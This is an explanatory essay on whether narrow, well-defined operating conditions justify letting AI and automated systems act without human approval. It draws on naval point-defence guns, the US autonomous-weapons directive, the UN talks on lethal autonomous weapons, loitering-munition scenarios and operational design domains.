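# Narrow, well-defined operating conditions as a criterion for AI autonomy

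## What it means to bound the situation an AI system acts in

Some machines act without a person approving each action. Lifts answer calls with no attendant, driverless metro trains carry passengers along track that nobody else can enter, and some naval guns, once switched on by the crew, fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. People who defend these arrangements tend to cite the situation more than the machine, since each machine works in only a few kinds of circumstances, which are easy to describe. Regulators, armed forces and software companies now reason in a similar way about AI systems, including ones that browse the web and write and run programs. How far that reasoning applies depends on what "narrow" and "well defined" mean, and on which part of the situation someone has limited.

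### Autonomy and intelligence

A system is autonomous, for this purpose, when it acts without a human approving each action. By this definition, autonomy begins at the fourth level of the user-involvement scale in *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), where the user only supervises and may step in. At the third level, the user must still confirm every action beforehand. The EU's AI Act, which *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes, also ties autonomy to independence from human involvement, as does the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the weapon can select and engage targets with no further input after someone has activated it. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a human watches and can stop.

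A machine can be autonomous without being complex. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, separated three things that people conflate when they talk about autonomy: how the human and the machine share control, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. These vary independently. A toaster and a land mine both use a simple mechanical switch and operate without a human once activated, but their risks are very different. A thermostat is also simple, and it can control the temperature of an empty house unsupervised. The human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen makes the same point in *Bounded Autonomy* with Phalanx and Goalkeeper, two naval guns of the kind described above. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without any AI, yet they meet the Pentagon's definition.

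Software agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, can have limited capabilities and still be highly autonomous. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that can only call a calculator but is highly autonomous if it works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. A far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treat the choice of role as a design decision. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how much it involves its user.

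Kaber, whose framework Schraagen discusses, uses a stricter definition of "autonomous". An agent must be able to keep functioning in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. By that standard, the naval guns are merely automated. Schraagen objects on practical grounds that this definition excludes countless weapons from the discussion even though their effects are just as lethal. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, says that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse its subcategories.

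### Narrow and well defined

An operating envelope is the set of conditions, tasks and actions within which a system may act autonomously. The envelope is bounded if it is both narrow (it covers few kinds of situation) and well defined (one can tell what falls inside it). The envelope of a driverless metro line comes close to being both. Either property can occur without the other, but they are easy to conflate because they often occur together.

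Chess is about as well defined as anything people do. A short rulebook settles which moves are legal, and competent players do not disagree about them. Yet the rules allow far more positions than any computer could list, and a good move in one position may be a blunder in another that differs by a single pawn. Chess is one kind of situation if we sort situations by the rules that govern them, but an enormous number if we sort them by the response they call for. The second way of sorting matters more for a system that will act alone, because it makes mistakes when a situation needs a different response from the one it gives.

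Landing an airliner after both engines have failed is the reverse case. It is one emergency with one aim, but an engineer could fill pages with surfaces, heights and weather and still not know where the operating conditions end. The engines may stop completely or still give a little thrust. The aircraft may be high enough to glide to a runway. If it is not, the pilot has to judge whether a river, a motorway or a ploughed field will serve, in whatever wind and light there is, perhaps with damaged controls.

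A definition can also be clear on paper but hard to apply at the moment of action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a submission to UN talks on autonomous weapons. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature", whereas a civilian bus becomes one while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it returns to civilian use. A lawyer who knows the bus's history can classify it correctly at any time, but a weapon that recognises targets by their shape doesn't have that information. A definition therefore has to be clear enough for whoever or whatever applies it to do so with the information available at the time.

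### What a limit can apply to

Designers can limit at least five things: the surroundings, the task, the available actions, the time and place, and the effects. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives an example of limited surroundings in which a mobile robot might be allowed to operate only when its work area is free of people, hazardous substances or other machines. A limit on the task might confine a weapon to certain types of target. The calculator-only agent is limited in its actions. Some weapons are limited in time and place, and may operate only for a set number of minutes within a set area. A spending cap on a purchasing agent limits its effects.

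Setting one of these limits does not set the others. A lift works only in its shaft, has a simple task and can take perhaps half a dozen actions. Its surroundings are much less limited, because anyone can walk in with anything. A child may have a hand near the door, or a trolley may stick out over the sill. There may be smoke on the floor where the doors are about to open. Even simple up-and-down movement can crush someone, and how far the lift's effects are limited depends on its brakes and door sensors.

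A thermostat has only two actions, on and off, but their consequences depend on what it controls. A fault may mean a cold evening if the thermostat heats a living room, but it can ruin the stock if the thermostat cools a refrigerator full of vaccines. Having only two actions also doesn't limit how long a thermostat operates, and it may run for years without anyone looking at it.

A chess engine's surroundings, task and actions are all exactly defined, and the worst effect it can have is a lost game. The effects are this limited because the engine's output goes to a screen, not because of the rules of chess. If someone attaches a robot arm to move the pieces, the game is just as well defined, but the system could also hit the opponent's hand.

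### Abilities, and what keeps a limit in place

All five are limits on the situation. A limit on a system's abilities, by contrast, restricts what it could do in any situation. Two of the examples from Fraunhofer show the difference. An industrial robot in a safety cage may be fast and strong, but the cage keeps people out of its reach. If someone opens the cage, the robot is as dangerous as ever. A surveillance robot that moves very slowly through public spaces has no cage and relies instead on its low speed, which limits it wherever it is used.

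The distinction is easier to miss in software. Withholding a web browser from an agent removes some of its actions, but the underlying model keeps whatever skill at research or fraud it learned in training. The calculator-only agent that Feng and colleagues describe would have the same envelope whether it ran on a weak model or the strongest one on the market, until someone added a second tool.

Limits also differ in whether anything outside the system enforces them. A declared limit, such as a line in an agent's instructions forbidding it to send email, is written down but depends on the system to follow it. An enforced limit rests on a mechanism that works regardless of what the system chooses. An agent with no email account and no network connection cannot send email, however it interprets its instructions. Lifts have long had enforced limits. If the car descends too fast, a mechanical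 governor triggers brakes that grip the guide rails, even when the electronic controller has failed.

How much this matters depends on the machine. On the naval guns, the crew enters minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed, and a fixed program compares each target with them. The program may contain errors, but it cannot reinterpret the numbers. A system that interprets instructions in ordinary language can reinterpret its limits, and one that goes on learning while in use might alter them. *Rolling text* (2025), a December negotiating draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), says that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This wording sets a result for states to achieve, so whether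 the limit is declared or enforced in a given weapon depends on how its engineers achieve it.

### Schraagen's "bounded autonomy"

This vocabulary comes partly from the chapter by Schraagen, who took the word "bounded" from the economist Herbert Simon. Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for his argument that people cannot reason about the full complexity of the problems they face, so they construct a simplified model and behave rationally with respect to it. Schraagen thinks that machines similarly act autonomously with respect to a simplified model of their surroundings, and that no existing system is autonomous without qualification.

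Schraagen then distinguishes mission autonomy from platform autonomy. Mission autonomy covers what a system should do and under which constraints, and it belongs to the humans, often hundreds of them, who design and test a weapon and plan its targets. Platform autonomy is the machine's capacity to select and engage targets by itself once those humans have set the constraints. On this account, a weapon can act without further approval and still be under human control, because humans exercised that control earlier.

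The phrase covers two distinct ideas. In Schraagen's general definition, a system's capacity is small compared with the variety of environments it would have to cope with, which is a limit on its abilities. When Schraagen turns to weapons, the bounds are mostly constraints that people impose on the situation. A gun might have either kind of limit without the other. Schraagen also applies the phrase to every current weapon, from the guided missile with a single assigned target to the loitering munition, which circles over an area until it detects a target of a given type, and regards the differences as matters of degree. That may well be an accurate description, but a term that fits all these weapons cannot be used to identify which ones should be allowed to act alone. To decide that, one has to examine how narrow and well defined each weapon's operating conditions are.

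### The criterion and where it is in use

Under this criterion, an AI system may act without human approval of each action if its situation is narrow and well defined. Official documents seldom state the criterion this plainly, and they usually combine it with other conditions.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) comes close to making narrow, well-defined operating conditions a criterion for autonomy. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt from that review if they defend a crewed platform or an occupied site against sudden or massed attacks and engage objects, not people. The exemption covers point defence, the short-range defence of one ship, vehicle or site against incoming missiles, shells or drones. For autonomous weapons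 in general, testing must give confidence that they will finish an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask an operator. The Department also requires its AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. An update to the directive was pending when Just Security published its article.

In the UN talks, the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS listed limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. It also called for a defined perimeter and for use only against military objects. A later draft, from July 2026, dropped the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked states to restore it by limiting targets to military objectives by nature. None of this is law yet. The talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within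 two years, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report published by The News International. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

The car industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the roads, speeds, weather and places in which an automated driving system is designed to function. Fraunhofer extends the idea to all kinds of AI systems, arguing that engineers can more easily account for all the relevant conditions when there are fewer of them.

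Companies that deploy software agents apply the criterion more as a design habit than as a written rule. For instance, a coding tool may let its agent edit files in one folder and run approved commands without asking, but require the user's permission for anything else. Feng and colleagues observe that even a fairly weak agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks, but they do not claim that a well-scoped task is enough to justify autonomy. In their framework, the developer still chooses how much to involve the user after the agent's abilities and environment are fixed. They suggest that an outside body could certify the chosen level of autonomy.

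## Point defence weapons and the rules that permit their autonomy

The Phalanx gun has guarded US warships against missiles since 1980, and people still cite it as an example of acceptable autonomy. It is a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon with its own radars. In manual mode, the system finds a target, works out where to aim and recommends firing, but a sailor has to press a button to fire. In automatic mode, it fires without waiting for a sailor. People are comfortable with this because the gun meets few kinds of situation and a person would often be too slow. The rules for autonomous weapons are based on both facts, often without separating them.

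### How Phalanx works in automatic mode

One radar sweeps the sky around the ship and measures the range, bearing and speed of whatever it detects. If an object might be a threat, a second radar with a narrower beam locks on and tracks its path.

A computer tests an object's path against preset criteria. The object's speed must be between a minimum and a maximum, which the crew can adjust within the system's limits. Its range must be decreasing, and its heading must bring it to the ship, or close enough that it could still turn and hit. These criteria exclude a gull, which is too slow, and an airliner passing at a distance, whose heading doesn't bring it close enough.

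If the object meets all the criteria and comes within the gun's range of about 1.5 km, the gun fires at up to 75 rounds a second. The tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing shells, and the computer measures how far the shells miss by and corrects the aim. The system keeps assessing the target, and once the object breaks up, crashes or stops meeting the criteria, the gun ceases fire and the system turns to the next target. The magazine holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of continuous fire.

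A sailor at a console can order the gun to hold fire or take it out of automatic mode at any time. The crew also makes some decisions in advance, such as when to switch automatic mode on and which speeds count as threatening. Cut-outs keep the gun from firing while it points at the ship's own masts and decks, regardless of the threat criteria or whether the sailor is paying attention.

Phalanx cannot query the transponders that military aircraft use to identify themselves to their own side, so its criteria use only an object's motion. The test gives a definite result for every object, but the crew cares whether the object is hostile, and motion is only a sign of that. Far out at sea it is a very good sign, because hardly anything except a missile flies low and fast straight at a warship. This depends on the surroundings, and no change to the program can make it true elsewhere. Near an airfield,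 or when friendly jets are returning to a carrier, the same criteria admit more objects that the crew would never want to hit.

### The time budget

A radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile rises above the horizon. For a radar at height *h*₁ and a missile at height *h*₂, both in metres, the distance in kilometres at which this happens is about

4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

The constant accounts for the Earth's curvature and the slight downward bending of radio waves by the atmosphere. With a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the result is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 m/s, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one at 900 m/s takes 31 seconds.

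| Where the missile is when the clock starts | Distance | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the horizon of an aircraft's radar at 1,000 m, above the ship | 140 km | 465 s | 155 s |
| On the horizon of the ship's radar at 20 m | 28 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| Already 9 km away when the radar picks it out from the waves | 9 km | 30 s | 10 s |
| At the edge of the gun's reach | 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |

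In ninety-two seconds, a sailor who is expecting an attack could probably approve fire against one slow missile that the radar detects on the horizon. But radars often lose small, low targets among reflections from the waves, which leaves less time, and the system needs part of that time to establish a track and for the shells to reach the missile.

The problem is much worse when several missiles arrive at once. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to check and approve each engagement and can handle only one at a time. In 31 seconds, the operator can approve three engagements. If the radar first detects the missiles at 9 km, the operator has time to approve engaging one fast missile or three slow ones, and an attacker who knows this will send more.

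The top row shows that the shortage of time depends on how the navy has arranged its sensors as well as on human reflexes. An aircraft with a good radar gives the crew several more minutes against the slower missile. A navy could sometimes make time for a human decision this way, but it would have to keep an aircraft up around the clock, and a lone frigate may not have one.

Time also limits what the sailor supervising the gun can do. Once the gun opens fire on a fast missile, the engagement may be over in less than two seconds, too fast for anyone to review. The power to stop the gun is more useful against mistakes that develop slowly. A helicopter returning at 70 m/s takes over two minutes to cover the last 9 km, so an attentive crew can hold fire if its speed falls within the range the gun is set to engage. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers the same distance in 36 seconds, which gives the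 crew much less time to act.

### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 1.2.c of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists the officials who must approve most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials must verify at both stages that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

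An approval covers a weapon together with its intended use, so the weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from the approved ones.

Paragraph 1.2.d then exempts four kinds of use from senior review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Another covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as a jammer. The exemption that fits Phalanx is for operator-supervised weapons that fire only at "materiel targets", in local defence, to stop attacks that are either "time-critical" or large enough to saturate the defences. The weapons must be defending an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed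 vehicles and vessels.

The conditions on the Phalanx exemption do different jobs, although the directive runs them together in one sentence.

The US Department of Defense defines an **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. This supervision is a safeguard on the weapon, but it does not narrow the conditions in which the weapon operates, since a crew can supervise the same gun in empty ocean or in a crowded strait.

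Restricting a weapon to materiel targets narrows its operating conditions by limiting its task. Missiles and drones vary less than people do, and software doesn't have to judge whether they are surrendering. But the American military uses "materiel" for equipment in general, including ships and aircraft. The condition therefore prevents the weapon from selecting a person as its target, but allows it to select an aircraft with a pilot inside.

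Restricting the weapon to local defence of one ship or site limits where it operates, though less strictly than it seems. The directive sets no maximum distance, and it allows networked defence, in which the weapon may be located away from the installation it protects. The requirement that people be present at the site or aboard the platform concerns what is at stake if the defence fails and does not make the airspace more predictable.

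The directive allows the weapon to intercept only a "time-critical or saturation attack", which narrows its task to reacting to attacks rather than searching for targets. The terms "time-critical" and "saturation" mostly give the reason for allowing autonomy, which is that a person could not keep up. A saturation attack may even make the situation less orderly, since it fills the sky with missiles, decoys and debris, and perhaps with friendly interceptors.

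The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles drops several of these conditions. It still requires an operator-supervised weapon and materiel targets, but it does not mention local defence or time-critical attacks, and the vehicles have nobody on board to protect. So the Pentagon does not make every exemption for a weapon that fires on its own depend on humans being too slow to respond.

### What the exemption leaves in place

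Exempt weapons don't need the review by the three senior officials, but they still have to pass tests. The directive's general policy and its section on testing apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers have to check the hardware and software, test the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After initial operational testing, any changes to the system need further tests to make sure they haven't degraded its critical safety features. Someone must also watch for changes in the operating environment that would require more testing. Exempt weapons also go through a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying military equipment.

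The directive also lets one of the reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements for senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

The exemption depends on how the military *intends* to use a weapon, and the department must document its finding that a weapon qualifies. Commanders must then ensure that nobody uses or modifies the weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt uses without specific approval. Because a gun that qualifies for the defence of a ship could physically fire somewhere else, the limit is largely declared rather than enforced, and commanders keep it through orders and discipline. That may be enough for a gun bolted to a deck, but it would be a weaker assurance for a truck-mounted version that a unit can drive into a town.

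The directive also does not apply to mines, which need no operator once armed, or to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace.

### Necessity and safety

There are two arguments for the point defence exemption. The argument from necessity is that a missile will hit before a person can approve the shot, so the choice is between an autonomous gun and no effective gun. The argument from safety is that the gun operates in a bounded situation, so engineers can test it there and the crew can expect it to fire at the right things. Both may hold for Phalanx on the open sea. But showing that the gun is necessary does not show that it is safe, because necessity concerns what happens if the gun does not fire, and safety also depends on what happens when it does.

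Suppose a ship will face *A* real attacks. Its point defence gun has a chance *m* of stopping each one if it acts alone and *h* if a person must approve first, and *L* people die if a missile gets through. Autonomy then saves roughly *A* × (*m* − *h*) × *L* lives. It also causes roughly *F* × *H* deaths, where *F* is the expected number of wrong engagements that a human approver would have prevented and *H* is the number of deaths from each. The argument from necessity amounts to the claim that *m* − *h* is large, with no estimate of *F* or *H*.

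Take a ship that expects two attacks, with *m* at 0.8, *h* at 0.2 and 50 deaths from a hit. Autonomy saves 60 lives. If the surroundings are so orderly that *F* is 0.01, and the worst likely mistake is to shoot down an aircraft with 200 people aboard, the expected cost is two lives. If the ship sails under a busy air route and *F* rises to 0.5, the cost is 100. The person at the console is just as slow in both cases. (This arithmetic counts a sailor and a passenger alike, although the sailor has accepted a risk that the passenger has not, and many people would weigh the passenger's death more heavily.)

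The need for autonomy can also increase as operating conditions become less well defined. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket and fire at it before it strikes. A rocket launched from 100 m away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second, which leaves far less time for a human to respond than a ship's crew would have. Yet the tank may be in a street, with its own infantry walking beside it and people in the doorways, and fragments from the interception can hit them. At sea there is much less to hit by mistake. Judging by urgency alone would give the tank the stronger case for autonomy, despite the greater risk to people nearby.

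Failing to fire also kills people, so a safe defence has to take the crew's lives into account, and a commander under attack may have to accept a risk that would be unacceptable in peacetime. This is why *L* belongs in the calculation. Necessity can justify accepting a *known* risk, but it cannot replace the testing and the knowledge of the surroundings that make the risk known. A shortage of time also doesn't show that a gun is the right thing to automate, since a ship could also automate its jammers and decoys, which do less damage when they respond to the wrong object.

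The arguments can be reconciled on a warship because the captain usually decides whether to switch on automatic mode before a missile approaches, and can take as long as he or she likes. Once a missile is on its way, the crew has only half a minute to respond. Before then, a human can judge whether the situation is bounded by checking which friendly aircraft are flying, how close the civilian air lanes are, and whether anyone is likely to attack.

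### The UN text and limits on every autonomous weapon

The US directive makes an exception for one defensive use. The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS, the UN group of experts, applies a similar idea to all autonomous weapons. It characterises them as systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand, or if it destroys only objects. Phalanx seems to qualify under this wording, though the text allows for states to exclude certain types of system later.

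The text sets four limits. Limiting the types of target narrows the task. Limiting duration restricts how out of date the commander's picture of the area can become, and limiting geographical scope restricts what the area can contain. Capping the number of engagements limits the damage the weapon can do if the situation differs from what was predicted, though it does little to make the situation more predictable. A separate measure requires that people can deactivate the weapon in good time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

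The stated purpose of the limits is to let those responsible for a weapon adequately anticipate and control its effects. This argument rests on safety alone, not on human slowness. The limits support a prohibition elsewhere in the text on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Showing that enemy missiles are fast would not satisfy that requirement.

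The text gives no figures for any of the four limits. Operations of ten minutes and ten hours both have a limited duration, and the text distinguishes acceptable limits only by the word "adequately". Diplomats probably could not have agreed on figures, and no single figure would suit both a minefield-clearing robot and a naval gun. But without figures, each state judges for itself whether its limits are tight enough.

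According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a new version of the rolling text followed on 5 June 2026, and the group's draft report on 7 July. By July, the text no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, a change the ICRC complained about. The July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", where the December text had asked for realistic simulations. It also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words that the December text does not contain. The draft therefore loosened a limit on the circumstances of use while requiring more evidence about the weapon itself. Neither is a good substitute for the other, because a weapon can recognise a type of vehicle very reliably and still be unable to determine who is using it that day.

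The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Its standing was disputed from the start. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Campaigners worried instead that the report was too weak. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called it heavily watered down and blamed both countries.

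### The decision in Geneva

The report went to a conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Support for negotiations had been growing for over a year. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the treaty, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). Halfway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

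The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a proposal can fail even with majority support, however large. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. According to Løvold, at around two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

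States now have until 2028 to work out an instrument, which could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The mandate no longer commits them to adopt restrictions, such as limits on duration, area or number of engagements. ABC News reported that both Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons, and that advocacy groups blame Russia for most of the obstruction. Løvold blames the two more evenly, arguing that both governments got what they wanted, a process that either can veto. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, but the change in the mandate's wording is consistent with this account.

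The ICRC had asked for much more. It regarded the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument in 2027, and it wanted that instrument to go beyond the existing law of war in two ways. It would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and it would ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Point defence against missiles would be lawful under both proposals, which would chiefly constrain weapons that search for their targets.

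### Weapons that roam

Loitering munitions search for their targets while circling in the air. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds radars by their emissions and dives on them. Its target description is about as exact as Phalanx's, perhaps more so, since a military radar has a recognisable signal. But the operator does not choose the particular radar, and may not know where it is or what is beside it.

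Under the US directive, a munition that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but the US Department of Defense does not count a general class or "a particular model of tank" as a specific group. The exemption for local defence does not cover searching for targets in this way, so the munition needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

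In January 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a two-day meeting of experts on where the limits for such weapons should lie. The participants included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, along with people from universities, campaign groups and the ICRC. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) reports their views on two hypothetical loitering munitions. They first reviewed each design for features or uses that should be off-limits, then discussed what controls they would want in particular operations.

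The anti-tank munition, Alpha-100, could circle for two hours over 20 square kilometres with a 20 kg payload. The basic version used fixed rules to identify enemy tanks with 85% accuracy. One variation used machine learning to raise this to 95%, and another used it to identify any vehicle serving a military purpose, such as a pick-up truck with a gun, with 88% accuracy. The anti-personnel munition, Beta-100, could circle for only 20 minutes. Different versions searched for enemy soldiers, senior officers (by their faces), or civilians taking part in the fighting.

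Most participants tolerated the use of Alpha-100 against tanks, even without a communication link to stop it, provided there were no civilians in the area. Their main reason was that a tank remains a lawful target for the whole two hours, so a commander can make the legal judgement in advance. Some wanted to allow only large, stationary targets whose destruction would bring a significant military advantage. A few objected to attacking crewed tanks at all, because they thought it dehumanising for a machine to inflict harm on people even indirectly.

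Participants found the pick-up truck scenario much less acceptable. Civilians might be present, and a truck can stop being a military target after the munition is launched. Every participant wanted significantly stricter controls, and more than half would have ruled out such targets altogether. Those who disagreed thought that tight limits on place, duration and scale could keep the commander's judgement valid, and that an autonomous munition might sometimes be better than the alternative weapon.

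Participants objected much more to the munition that targeted trucks than to the basic one that targeted tanks, even though it was slightly more accurate (88% against 85%). They evidently cared less about the error rate than about whether a human judgement made at launch would still be correct when the munition struck. The type of target and the possible presence of civilians changed together, so the exercise cannot show how much each contributed. Most of the participants were also lawyers in the law of war, who might be expected to focus on a target's legal status. An engineer might have asked first what the 85% measured, and how many of the remaining 15% would be civilian vehicles such as farm tractors.

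They disagreed about whether autonomous weapons may attack people at all, though most agreed that such weapons should in principle never target civilians who are taking part in hostilities. Bruun found more agreement on the underlying principle that people should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects well enough for the targeting decision to remain theirs.

Area and time only partly explain the contrast with point defence. A circle of 20 square kilometres has a radius of about 2.5 km. Phalanx's reach of 1.5 km covers about 7 square kilometres, and a crew may leave it in automatic mode for longer than two hours. By those measures the munition is only moderately less confined than the gun. The two weapons differ more in how objects become targets. Phalanx engages only objects flying at the ship, and its crew is aboard, watching the same airspace. Alpha-100 selects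 among objects on the ground that are there for reasons unrelated to it, and the people who launched it may have no link to it, so they rely on what they knew at take-off.

The reason for removing the human is also different. A ship's crew has too little time to respond to an incoming missile, but the operator of a munition that circles for two hours has plenty. Bruun notes that one of the main military attractions of autonomy in these munitions is that a weapon without a communication link resists jamming. This is also a kind of necessity, but like the lack of time, it doesn't show that removing the human is safe.

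The four limits in the UN text would be easy to set for Alpha-100: enemy tanks, two hours, 20 square kilometres and one strike. All four are definite, and an engineer could enforce the time and area limits with a timer and a position check. The limits would be just as easy to set for the truck-hunting version, with "trucks" in place of "tanks". But while two hours may be short enough for a tank in empty country, even ten minutes may be too long for a pick-up, because it can unload its fighters and collect a family in that time.

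## The argument from a bounded situation to autonomy

Exact limits, like those on the truck-hunting munition, don't justify autonomy by themselves. They do so, if at all, as part of a longer argument that people who cite the ship's gun rarely spell out. It has five premises:

1. People can describe the situation well enough to test the system in it.
2. The test results hold throughout the situation.
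3. The system acts only inside the situation, or detects that it has left and falls back safely.
4. The worst harm possible inside the situation is tolerable.
5. The limits stay as approved.

The conclusion is that a system that has passed its tests may act without a human approving each action, not that it should. Whether autonomy is worth having depends on its benefits, such as responding faster than a ship's crew can.

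A well-defined envelope helps testers write tests and helps the system or its crew notice a domain exit, when actual conditions no longer match those of the envelope. A narrow envelope gives testers fewer conditions to cover. But a failure within a narrow, well-defined envelope could still be catastrophic, and someone can widen the envelope later. Boundedness therefore supports the first three premises, but the claims about tolerable harm and stable limits need separate support.

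### Describing the situation

Engineers can describe most of a naval gun's situation in numbers, including the possible speeds, heights and directions of incoming missiles, how many may arrive together, and how rough the sea may be. They can fly target drones at a ship on an empty range and simulate whatever is too expensive or dangerous to stage. This makes the first premise plausible for point defence at sea. The premise would be false if the description left out something that changes the outcome, or if no test could recreate it. For example, engineers listing threats could easily omit a friendly helicopter returning with a damaged radio, because it is not a threat.

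Car makers rely on the same premise when they test car parts. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock note that engineers can define a typical component's operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. Manufacturers test a curtain airbag, for instance, across a range of temperatures and impacts. A whole self-driving car meets conditions too varied and unpredictable to recreate in this way, so its developers also need to test it extensively on public roads.

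A description of an operating domain can include only what occurs to its writers. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid add a subtler problem for systems that learn from data. Engineers describe the domain in human terms, such as road layouts, signs, fog and pedestrians. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and those terms may not separate the inputs it handles well from the ones it handles badly. Ryan and McDermid show a piece of street art on a building that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. Few engineers would list murals as a hazard alongside fog, and fog may impair the network less than it impairs a human driver. They argue that more detailed descriptions and more training data will at best close a few gaps, and may give engineers false confidence.

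They propose examining the trained network to find where it performs reliably, then designing detectors and safeguards for the gaps. They say they are unsure how feasible this is. Engineers would also have to repeat much of the work after retraining, because retraining can move the gaps.

Recorded data can supply some of what experts forget. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, accept that expert descriptions are often incomplete, particularly where conditions interact in complex ways, as weather does. Their method starts from a set of recorded operating conditions. Each recorded point gets a bump-shaped function that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new set of conditions *x*, the method combines the *N* bumps into one score:

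*s*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *s*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *s*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *s*ₙ(*x*)), with *n* = *N*

If only two recorded points are near enough to matter and they give 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conditions count as inside the domain if their score reaches a threshold, which engineers calibrate on recorded conditions they held back. If the data include points outside the domain, the method shrinks the bumps near them until those points score well below the threshold. The result can capture combinations that no expert thought to write down, but only among quantities that somebody recorded. If nobody logged whether friendly aircraft had working radios, engineers can't learn from the data that this matters.

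A better reply to the omission objection is that testers don't need a complete list of conditions if they draw trials at random from real operation. Conditions that nobody thought of then turn up in the trials about as often as they do in use. Random sampling works poorly for rare conditions. One that arises once in 10,000 operations has only a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 trials.

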